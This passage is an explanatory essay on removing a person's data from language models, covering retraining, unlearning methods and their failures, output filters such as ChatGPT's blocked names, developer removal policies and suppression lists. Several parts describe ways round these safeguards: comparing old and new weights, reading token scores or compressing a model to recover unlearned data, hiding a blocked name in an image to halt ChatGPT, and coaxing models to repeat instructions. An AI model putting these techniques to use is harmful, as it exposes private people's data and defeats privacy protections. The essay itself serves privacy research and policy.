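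Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Since retraining alone can change which addresses a model produces, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data for comparison. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion exposed more new addresses than the comparison models did. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, so they were probably close to being extractable before the deletion.

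Adding addresses and removing them can both expose people without contradiction, because the two experiments count different things. Suppose a model produces 50 addresses, the developer deletes them all, and the retrained model produces 20 others. The total has fallen, as the adding experiment would suggest, but 20 people who had seemed safe are now exposed. In the real experiment, the total eventually reached zero.

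The method of choosing tokens also differed. The 7.5-fold increase comes from random sampling, which lets less likely addresses appear. In the removal experiment, the model always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt could produce only one answer. If the address in that answer is deleted and the model retrained, the next most likely address may take its place. A count of zero in the last round therefore doesn't mean that the model had memorised no addresses. In these models, random sampling could extract up to 800 times as many addresses as always choosing the most probable token.

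Borkar and colleagues got these results by fine-tuning fairly small models on text into which they had inserted many addresses. They deleted large groups of addresses at once, including a tenth of the total. Deleting one person's text from a corpus of trillions of tokens would be a much smaller change, and its effect on any one other person is probably tiny. They didn't measure how deletion affects other people in models trained from scratch on web text, or for other kinds of personal data. Deleting a large monthly batch of people's text would be closer to their experiment. A developer could check for the effect by repeating its whole audit on the new model, including for people who never asked to be deleted.

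### When the old model is still available

Retraining protects people less if someone has kept the previous version of the model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared small language models fine-tuned with and without a set of news articles and other text. Where the new model gives a word a much lower probability than the old one, the deleted text is a likely reason. In one test, an attacker had the first half of each deleted passage and tried to recover the second. The attacker recovered it exactly in 0.4 per cent of cases with the retrained model alone, 10.1 per cent with the old model alone, and 22.4 per cent with both.

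Comparing the versions of a model before and after a deletion may also reveal whose data the developer deleted. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows this for models simpler than language models. The comparison identified the deleted records with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. Someone who had downloaded the old weights could try the same with Marta's post. Deleting many people's text in one batch and changing other parts of the corpus at the same time would probably make her harder to identify.

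## Changing the weights without training again

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to imitate retraining without someone's data. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, such as Marta's post, and a retain set, which is everything else, then trains the existing model a little further with a new objective. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. If this worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the model's answers that her post had been in the corpus.

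For some simpler models, researchers have algorithms that change the weights and a proof of how close the result is to retraining without the deleted data. These algorithms have to calculate how every pair of weights jointly affects the model's errors, and a model with a billion weights has about 500 quadrillion pairs. Practical methods for large language models have no such proof, so developers can judge them only by testing.

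### Training in reverse

Jang and colleagues used the most direct method. Ordinary training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a low loss means the model predicts the passage well. Jang and colleagues changed the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, a method called gradient ascent. Suppose Marta's email address has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. It would then produce the whole address about 35 per cent of the time. If gradient ascent lowers each probability to 0.1, the chance falls to one in ten billion.

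The developer also has to know when to stop. Jang and colleagues used two measures:

- Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage that the model ranks first, given the text before them.
- For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the beginning of the passage and let it continue. They then calculated what share of the ten-token sequences in its continuation also appeared in the rest of the original. They did this for beginnings of every length and took the average.

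The researchers considered a passage forgotten when its accuracy and extraction scores were both no higher than the averages for 10,000 passages the model had never seen. Those averages are above zero because some text is easy to predict. For their largest model, they were 34.0 per cent for accuracy and 5.5 per cent for extraction.

They tested the method on three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile. In each test, they tried to make the model forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each, chosen from a set known to be fairly easy to extract. The table shows averages over five such samples.

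| Scores before and after (per cent) | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood | 30.9 → 1.0 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 70.4 → 1.6 |
| Memorisation accuracy | 77.4 → 27.4 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 93.4 → 31.0 |
| Nine general tests | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Four dialogue tests | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The smallest model lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, while the largest lost very little. Jang and colleagues calculated that retraining took about 3.5 million times as much computing as unlearning. At that ratio, handling a deletion request would cost the developer of Olmo 3 less than a dollar in computing, compared with $2.75 million for a new model.

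They also tested OPT, a family of similar models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training text. The OPT model with 2.7 billion weights had an extraction likelihood of 25.6 per cent on the same passages. Unlearning therefore protected the 32 chosen passages much better than deduplication did, but deduplication also helps people who never request deletion.

Jang and colleagues found that unlearning 128 passages at once made models of every size noticeably worse. When they unlearned the same passages in four successive batches, the models' general scores hardly changed, the earlier batches stayed forgotten, and the later ones took less time. This is convenient for a developer who receives requests throughout the year. But requests from thirty people with five documents each would exceed 128 passages in the first month, and Jang and colleagues did not test what happens after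 dozens of batches.

The effect on the model also depended on the kind of text it forgot. Forgetting eight passages from the Enron emails lowered the middle-sized model's average score by 0.4 percentage points, while forgetting eight from patents lowered it by 4.5. The researchers suggest that forgetting lists and code harms a model less than forgetting ordinary prose. Removing Marta's address may therefore do less harm than removing her account of her symptoms.

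The stopping rule checks only the passage that the developer trained against. A model could pass it for Marta's post and still reveal her illness, using what it learned from the replies that quote her. Training until the rule is met can also suppress the passage too much. When memorisation accuracy had fallen far enough in the largest model, extraction likelihood was 1.6 per cent, well below the 5.5 per cent for unseen text. In one example, a model that had reproduced a publisher's list of office addresses now continued it with "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." A retrained model would probably have generated a plausible but made-up address. Someone who enters the start of Marta's post and gets nonsense could guess that she had asked for its deletion.

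### A loss with a lower limit

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit as a probability approaches zero. It keeps changing the weights as strongly as before, even after the model has forgotten a passage. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting breakdown catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, forgetting improved for six steps, then got much worse as the model broke down.

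Their alternative, negative preference optimisation, minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

The average is over the forget set. p_old is the original model's probability for the unwanted answer, and p_new is the adjusted model's. The ratio starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the adjustment lowers p_new. The loss also falls towards zero but can't go below it.

Each example pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio. With β set to 1, the strength is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. A forgotten answer therefore almost stops affecting the weights. If β is close to zero, the strength stays near 1 and the method is almost the same as gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues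 proved that the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under their method.

The researchers tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers could build a model for comparison with little compute, by fine-tuning the original Llama 2 without the authors to be forgotten. They then used a statistical test to check whether the two models' answers differed, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as success.

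When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, negative preference optimisation combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With extra tuning, it also passed when the model had to forget 90 per cent of them. But passing means only that the test found no difference. For the easiest task, forgetting two authors, the test used only 40 questions, which may be why some older methods also passed.

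The adjusted model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly. A retrained model's guesses look similar, so by the definition of unlearning this is a good result. But it would be a bad result for Marta if the model told her neighbours that she had some other disease, and it could break the accuracy rule that noyb cited in its complaint about ChatGPT. Training the model to answer "I don't know" would avoid this, but in the same experiments, models trained that way also began to give that answer to common-sense questions.

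### Patients' names in hospital records

The passages from the Pile and the fictional authors only loosely resemble real personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from the summaries, a task that doesn't require patients' names, and then tried to extract names from the models.

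The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with several defences. One was differential privacy with an ε of 6. Another was UnDial, an unlearning method that trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted token's score reduced. The researchers also used direct preference optimisation, from which Zhang and colleagues derived their method, to train the model on pairs of texts so that it would prefer a version with the names masked to the original.

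After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 1 billion weights produced fewer than one correct name on average when given the 50 tokens before each name, so the researchers made the test easier by adding the first letter of the name. The figures are averages over repeated training runs, except those for the original model.

| Model | Correct names, counting repeats | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 25 | 15 |
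| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.0 | 13.0 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorisation by only about 40 per cent. The table can be read more favourably. The original model was not trained on the summaries, so its 25 correct names must be guesses or names from other training data. Fine-tuning added about 21, and differential privacy removed about 18 of those. The number of different names hardly changed in any row, so this test can't show that a defence protected more individual patients. The original model is also an imperfect baseline, because fine-tuning on summaries without names might have changed how often it guesses.

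The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. In single runs across several datasets, unlearning and preference training generally looked better than differential privacy. When the researchers trained the small model repeatedly, differential privacy did best and varied least between runs. On a model with 8 billion weights, with one run per method, preference training reduced the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while differential privacy and UnDial left it at about 50.

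Szep and colleagues applied UnDial to one set of names and tested the model on others, to see whether it would reveal less personal data in general. Those results do not measure how well unlearning handles a deletion request. To answer Marta's request, a developer would train the model not to reveal her details specifically, which should be easier.

They also compared their test with more elaborate prompts and found that prompting with the true preceding text gives an approximate lower bound on what an attacker can extract. If an unlearned model does not reproduce the rest of Marta's post when given its start, other prompts might still extract it.

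### Looking for the weights that hold the data

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation can change any weight in the model. Other methods try to find where the model stores a fact and change only those weights. AlphaEdit relies on the assumption that certain early and middle layers work like a lookup table from subjects to facts about them. It edits those layers only in directions that should leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex compares the changes that the forget set and the retain set would each make to the weights, and adjusts only the parts of the network where those changes differ.

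Checking whether such a method found the right weights is difficult, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores an email address. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the details of 1,200 invented people. They further trained open models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on a mix of these details and ordinary text. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups supplied people to forget, and the other three supplied people to remember.

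They then applied AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. SimNPO is a newer version of negative preference optimisation that adjusts for answer length and doesn't need the original model for comparison, and they call it the state of the art among methods of its kind. As a benchmark, they added an "oracle", a simple combination of gradient ascent and ordinary training that was given the locations of the weights to change. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model.

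| Method | Tokens still right in addresses to forget (per cent) | Tokens still right in details to keep (per cent) | Change on a general-knowledge test (points) | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

The localisation score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately. None of the three real methods scored above 0.516 for any kind of data in either model. MemFlex damaged the details it was meant to keep, although its results in the other columns look nearly as good as the oracle's. For those details, the model still ranked the right tokens first but gave the complete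 answers a probability close to zero.

SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on the general-knowledge test by between 25 and 31 points, depending on the kind of data the model had to forget. The smaller model lost at most 2.9 points, so the settings may have suited it better, although the researchers had tuned them separately for each model.

Boglioni and colleagues next tested whether the forgotten data would come back. They briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other invented people, then asked for each forgotten person's details 200 times. They recovered a large share of the forgotten email addresses from AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer from SimNPO and the fewest from the oracle. For phone numbers and driving licences, they recovered as few from SimNPO as from the oracle. Some of the recovered email addresses may have been guesses, since each model had 200 attempts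 per person.

The oracle's success suggests that changing the right weights makes forgetting more durable. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary models, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the data over randomly chosen weights, whereas AlphaEdit targets the layers where earlier research suggested that models naturally store facts. The researchers did check the scores within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit and found no improvement. But they acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store a memory in any one place, in which case there are no right weights to find. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which would have to be done before Marta's request arrives.

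### Suppressing a feature

A related approach is to look for personal data in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents these numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognisable things, such as a phone number coming next. If one does, a developer could suppress it. This changes the calculation but not the weights, so it is not unlearning in the strict sense.

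Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, examined this approach. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on artificial medical notes that ended with a name, a patient number, a phone number and an email address. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders at three layers. With four kinds of data, that made 36 cases. In each case they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct personal data, and changed the activations as follows:

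new activation = old activation − 2 × strength of the feature × direction of the feature

Subtracting the feature once would cancel it, and subtracting it twice reverses it. Earlier studies mostly judged success by whether the personal data became less probable, and 17 of the 36 cases succeeded by that standard.

The researchers then replaced the feature's direction with a random one and made a change of the same size. If the random change worked just as well, the feature had no special connection to personal data, and the intervention had merely disturbed the model. To pass, a case had to beat the random change by a factor of five, both in lowering the probability of the correct tokens and in moving them down the model's ranking. Only one case passed, for names in a middle layer of Llama 3.1. With the factor lowered to two, only two more passed.

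It matters to Marta whether her details disappear for a specific reason or because of a general disturbance to the model, which affects everything else the model does. Accuracy on medical and general tests changed by no more than one point in the case that passed, but dropped by 12 to 34 points in two cases that failed. No company would keep such a damaging change in a product for long, and removing it would bring the personal data back.

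Lee and colleagues also tried choosing features by how often they were active just before the personal data. Of 150 candidates, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction. The researchers tested only one autoencoder design and fine-tuned models of one size, and they do not rule out that a better way of choosing features would work.

### How a model can pass a test without forgetting

All these studies judge forgetting from the outside, and each kind of test can give false reassurance.

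The most common test is to ask the model for the data again. The weakest version repeats the prompt that the developer trained against. Rewording the question is a better test, though it made little difference in Boglioni and colleagues' work. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model got 9.8 per cent of the tokens right with the original questions and 10.3 per cent with paraphrases. A harder test gives the model part of the answer or a translation, or asks many times. As in any audit, the result is only a lower bound on what the model retains.

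A model that never outputs the data may still reveal it through the scores it gives every possible token before choosing one. Anyone who downloads an open model can read these scores. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers used them to recover private information that models had supposedly unlearned. If the correct digit of a phone number has only dropped from the highest score to the second highest, the model will output a wrong number, but someone who can read the scores may work out the right one.

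The most convincing test of approximate unlearning is comparison with a retrained model, because approximate unlearning is supposed to imitate retraining. But a developer who could retrain for every request wouldn't need unlearning, so researchers make the comparison on small models and on data added during fine-tuning, as in TOFU. A method that passes this test may still fail on a post that was among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

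The data may also come back later. In LACUNA, fine-tuning on other people's details brought some of it back, and developers routinely fine-tune their models. Compression can have the same effect. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits to run a model on cheaper hardware, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which this partly restored forgotten knowledge. Rounding is a likely explanation. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.5312 to 0.5287 and the compressed model keeps two decimal places, both values become 0.53. Developers should therefore test the compressed version that people will use, and test again after every update.

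Membership tests use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. If a test detects Marta's post before unlearning but not afterwards, that is some evidence of forgetting. These tests are often weak on large language models, though, because one post among billions changes the model very little. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that chance variation in training and in the choice of tokens also makes detection harder. A test that does no better than guessing after unlearning may have done no better before it, so the developer has to report both results.

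### Removing data or suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for both removal, where the data has no influence on the weights, and suppression, where the model is less likely to output the data. Retraining achieves removal for whatever text the developer deletes. They say most methods for generative models, including those that adjust the weights, aim at suppression, and they think these methods are more like training a model to behave well than making it forget.

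Removing a post's influence from the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will stop outputting the information in it, or vice versa. A model can stop outputting Marta's address while its weights still reflect her post, and a model retrained without her post can still produce the address by guessing. In an example from the paper, a user enters some public details about a person, and the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people. Deleting that person's own records would not prevent this inference.

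Whether removal or suppression matters depends on the complaint. Suppressing information in a model's answers does not resolve the objection that a company used someone's writing without permission. It does directly address an objection to what strangers can find out, which removal alone may not. Marta has both complaints, because she took her post down before the developer trained on it and the chatbot's answers now disclose her illness.

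Suppression has sometimes been legally acceptable. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to stop showing certain results to people searching from within the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. They expect courts to judge suppression in a language model by whether the company made a reasonable effort, using as evidence how hard the information is to extract afterwards. The EDPB's draft is stricter and would require a guarantee before unlearning replaces output filters or retraining.

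Supporters of unlearning can reply that a large reduction in leakage is worth having even without a guarantee. Bogen and colleagues allow that the methods may have limited benefits. The person most likely to learn of Marta's illness from a chatbot is a neighbour who types in her name, not someone who fine-tunes the model or studies its token scores. If unlearning reduces the chance of an answer about her from 70 per cent to 2 per cent, it removes most of the harm she is worried about. It is also much quicker than waiting for a retrained model.

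This reply is persuasive for a chat service, where the developer controls the weights and can watch for new leaks. It is much weaker for an open model, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy. Anyone who kept the earlier version can also ignore the new one or compare the two, which may reveal more than either does alone. Unlearning can also harm people who made no request, as SimNPO's 28.8-point loss shows. A developer would also need to check whether unlearning exposes other people's data, as retraining sometimes does.

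If the developer told Marta "We have deleted your data from the model" after gradient ascent, that would be untrue, and she might stop asking. An accurate answer would say that the developer has removed her post from its corpus and made the current model much less likely to repeat it, and that the next model will train without it. To check the claim about the current model, the developer has to keep her details somewhere, because it can't test for an email address it no longer has.

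## Blocking outputs and replying to the person

Retraining can take months, and unlearning needs careful testing, but on the day Marta writes, a developer can use an output filter to stop a chatbot from giving out her diagnosis. The filter checks answers before users see them. The developer can also check prompts, so that the model never starts answering a forbidden question.

### Strings, classifiers and instructions

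The simplest filter blocks any question or answer that contains a listed string. If the list contains "Marta Lindqvist", the filter stops questions that name her. It also stops an answer that names her when someone asks who in the town has multiple sclerosis. But a neighbour who asks whether the school librarian is ill can still learn that she has multiple sclerosis, because neither the question nor the answer contains Lindqvist's name. Filters for longer passages have a similar weakness. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every verbatim copy of training text, but they could still extract the content by asking for it in a slightly different style.

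A second model, called a classifier, can instead estimate from an answer's meaning how likely it is to disclose, for example, a private person's health. It could catch the answer about the librarian, and it would protect people who never send a request. However, it has to distinguish a disclosure about someone else from a user's questions about their own illness, and a private person from a politician whose illness is news. In a service that gives a billion answers a day, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would block about a million harmless ones.

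The third method is to instruct the model, either in text it receives before every conversation or through further training. An instruction not to reveal private people's health can cover cases that nobody listed, but the model may not always follow it, as Wen and Li found with their agents. An instruction that names Marta is worse, because it puts her illness into the prompt, and users sometimes get models to repeat their instructions.

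Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated the OpenAI models behind early versions of ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse to provide private or sensitive information. The regulators found that OpenAI defined such information much more narrowly than the law does, since the law also covers opinions and rumours about people.

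### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media found that two law professors' names, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list, and attributed the errors to a fixed filter on the chatbot's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models, so the block was part of the chat product and did not change the models' weights.

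OpenAI didn't explain why it had blocked most of the names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. The company agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, who said that OpenAI had never contacted him. Ars Technica inferred that complaints about such inventions had led to the other blocks too. That explanation doesn't fit the block on the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days.

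Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and the filter couldn't tell them apart. In Ars Technica's example, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let strangers interfere with the service. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have hidden a blocked name in a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

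A narrower rule would do less damage. A filter for John Smith, the roofer from Halford, could block only text that contains both his name and a word such as "gambling". It would still block some questions about other John Smiths, and it would miss an answer that said he "lost everything on the horses". OpenAI has since told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can block particular details about a public figure while leaving the rest available. With that method, ChatGPT could have discussed Turley's legal work without repeating the invented scandal.

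### What the developers offer

Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can ask the company to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's responses, with or without an account. Marta would have to send the details that appear in the responses, links to chats that contain them, her reasons, and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Health information counts in favour of removal, especially if the person didn't mean to make it public, while a professional role can count against it. Even if OpenAI agrees, the data stays on other websites and in search engines.

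According to the Canadian investigation, OpenAI first checks that the details in a request belong only to the person asking, for example through an email address or phone number. It may then add the person's name to a blocklist, which it applies to prompts and answers, and filter the information out of later training runs. OpenAI told the regulators that it can't currently untrain a model. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one piece of text spreads across billions of weights, and no record shows which text changed which weight.

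This procedure offers little to people with common names, such as John Smith. If OpenAI can't tie a text to one person, it neither blocks nor corrects the information, however damaging, and tells the person only whether their name appears in the training data. The regulators wrote that verification "will often not be possible", and OpenAI gave them no figure for how often it succeeds. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, since blocking every John Smith would repeat the David Mayer problem on a much larger scale.

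Other companies promise less. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that, under some privacy laws, people may object to the use of their data or ask for corrections to inaccurate answers from Gemini, its chatbot. They can use a web form or an option below the answer. The notice doesn't specify whether Google would change the model, the corpus or only the answers.

Anthropic invites people to report when its chatbot, Claude, gives answers that contain their data, and asks for the prompt, a screenshot or the web addresses involved. It promises to consider each request under local law, but says it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data because it doesn't link what it collects to individuals.

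Meta goes furthest in ruling out deletion. Redact, which sells software for deleting online posts, quotes a Meta form in which the company says it offers no way to access, correct or delete third-party information used to develop its AI. People in the EU and the UK can still object to that use.

None of these companies claims to remove a person's data from an existing model's weights. OpenAI makes the most specific offer, which applies to its models' answers. OpenAI adds in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) that it considers requests about inaccurate answers in light of "the technical capabilities of our models".

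### Ways around the filter

A filter is software separate from the model, so it works only where the developer runs it. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without the filter and ask about Marta. The developer could ask everyone who downloads the model to install the blocklist, but that would give them the names of the people who asked for privacy.

If the chatbot searches the web for Marta, it may find the newspaper article and the two replies that still quote her post, even if the model itself contains no information about her. When the Canadian regulators put the same questions to GPT-4 with web search and GPT-3.5 without it, GPT-4 disclosed more personal information, though other differences between the models may partly explain this. OpenAI now also uses search to handle correction requests, by prompting the model to look up current information about the person.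 This helps someone like Hood, about whom accurate reports exist, but it doesn't help Marta, because the information she wants kept out of answers is accurate.

An output filter can check answers that come from a web search as well as those that come from the weights. Unlearning and retraining change only the weights, so a developer that has retrained a model without Marta's data may still need a filter.

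### Whether hiding the data is enough

As with unlearning, the argument for accepting a filter is that it prevents most of the harm Marta is worried about. A filter also works immediately. Search engines already meet some deletion requests in a similar way, by removing a link while the page stays online.

Canada's federal regulator partly accepted this argument. It had found that OpenAI failed to give people a way to have their data deleted from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but concluded that the company's newer measures, taken together, are an adequate way to do so. Those measures include masking personal information before training and blocking answers, so the decision doesn't support relying on blocking alone. Canadian law also has no explicit right to deletion, though people can withdraw their consent, and companies may keep data only as long as they need it. According to the Office of the Privacy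 Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI has since retired the older ChatGPT models trained in breach of Canadian law, which did more for people whose data was in them than blocking outputs could.

In a comment on the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues against counting filters in a developer's favour. It says filters leave the data in the weights and only keep it "from showing", so a regulator that gives credit for them is rewarding effort rather than any reduction in the intrusion. The comment also rejects the comparison with search engines, because removing a search result works for the person concerned and anyone can check it, whereas nobody can remove one person's data from a trained model.

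If a filter stops a neighbour from getting Marta's diagnosis from the chatbot, it reduces the intrusion on her, whatever remains in the weights. The developer can remove the data by retraining the model, but this is expensive. European law covers storing personal data as well as disclosing it. If an audit with the filter switched off shows that the model can still produce Marta's diagnosis, the developer still holds that information and has only restricted access to it. A filter can therefore prevent disclosure without settling the question of erasure, but it can't prevent disclosure if the weights are openly released.

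### A list of people who asked to be forgotten

To keep Marta's data out of later models, the developer needs a suppression list, a record of what to exclude. Without one, the next crawl may collect a copy of her post from another site, and nobody will know to remove it. The EDPB suggests that developers offer a list that people can join before collection begins, by supplying information that identifies them on particular websites.

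To honor Marta's request to be forgotten, the developer must store data about her. The list may also be more revealing than the corpus. Her post was one of billions of documents, but a list entry with her name and "multiple sclerosis" states in one line what she wants to hide. The developer has to keep the entry for as long as it trains models, which could be longer than the forum stays online. Outsiders can also discover entries without stealing the list, as users did in 2024 by typing names into ChatGPT until it stopped responding.

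Developers can reduce the risk by storing less. To exclude a forum thread from the next crawl, they need only its web address. For an email address or phone number, they can store a hash, the short code that deduplication software also uses, so that the removal list contains no readable addresses or numbers. The software then hashes every email address and phone number in the new text and removes any whose hash is on the list.

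Hashing has two weaknesses. It matches only exact strings, because changing a single character produces a completely different code, so it can't recognise "marta at example dot org" or a description of the librarian. Someone who steals the list can also work out what is on it by hashing guesses and comparing the codes. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second would try them all in ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the thief doesn't have the key. The developer has the key and can still check whether Marta is on the list, so the codes remain personal data.

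The developer also needs evidence that it carried out the request. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request for this purpose. The developer can keep this record separate from the filter and restrict access to the few employees who handle complaints. The chatbot can give the same refusal to every question about a private person's health, so that a refusal about Marta doesn't reveal whether she complained.

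### What to tell the person

Suppose the developer has deleted Marta's post and the passages that quote it, kept the newspaper article, and added a filter, but has not changed the weights. An accurate reply would cover these points.

| Subject | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Corpus | We deleted your post and two quotations of it from our training files. We kept the newspaper article, for the reasons given below. |
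| Model | The current model trained on your post. We have not changed its weights. |
| Answers | Our chatbot now blocks answers about your health that include your name. The block does not cover copies of the model that other people have downloaded. |
| Tests | We asked 40 questions about you, 100 times each. The chatbot disclosed your illness in 280 of the 4,000 answers before the block and in none afterwards. |
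| Next model | Training starts in March from new weights, without the text we deleted. |
| Records | We are keeping your name, the thread's address and this correspondence so that we can apply the block and show what we did. |

A company should use the word "deleted" in the first row only if it has also removed the post from its raw data. The Canadian regulators noted that OpenAI masks personal information before training but keeps the unfiltered web data. A company that does this can still tell Marta that later models will train without her post. If it found nothing about her, it should list what it searched for, since the searches may have missed some pages.

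Even with no disclosures in 4,000 test answers, the true disclosure rate for those questions could be about one in 1,300. The reply should name the version the developer tested. If the next model will start from the current weights, as Apertus 1.5 did, the developer has to state that in the reply.

Because the developer is keeping the newspaper article, the GDPR requires it to explain why and to tell Marta that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. She can also ask the newspaper to change the article and the forum to remove the quotations. If they do, other companies' chatbots won't find the removed text in web searches either.
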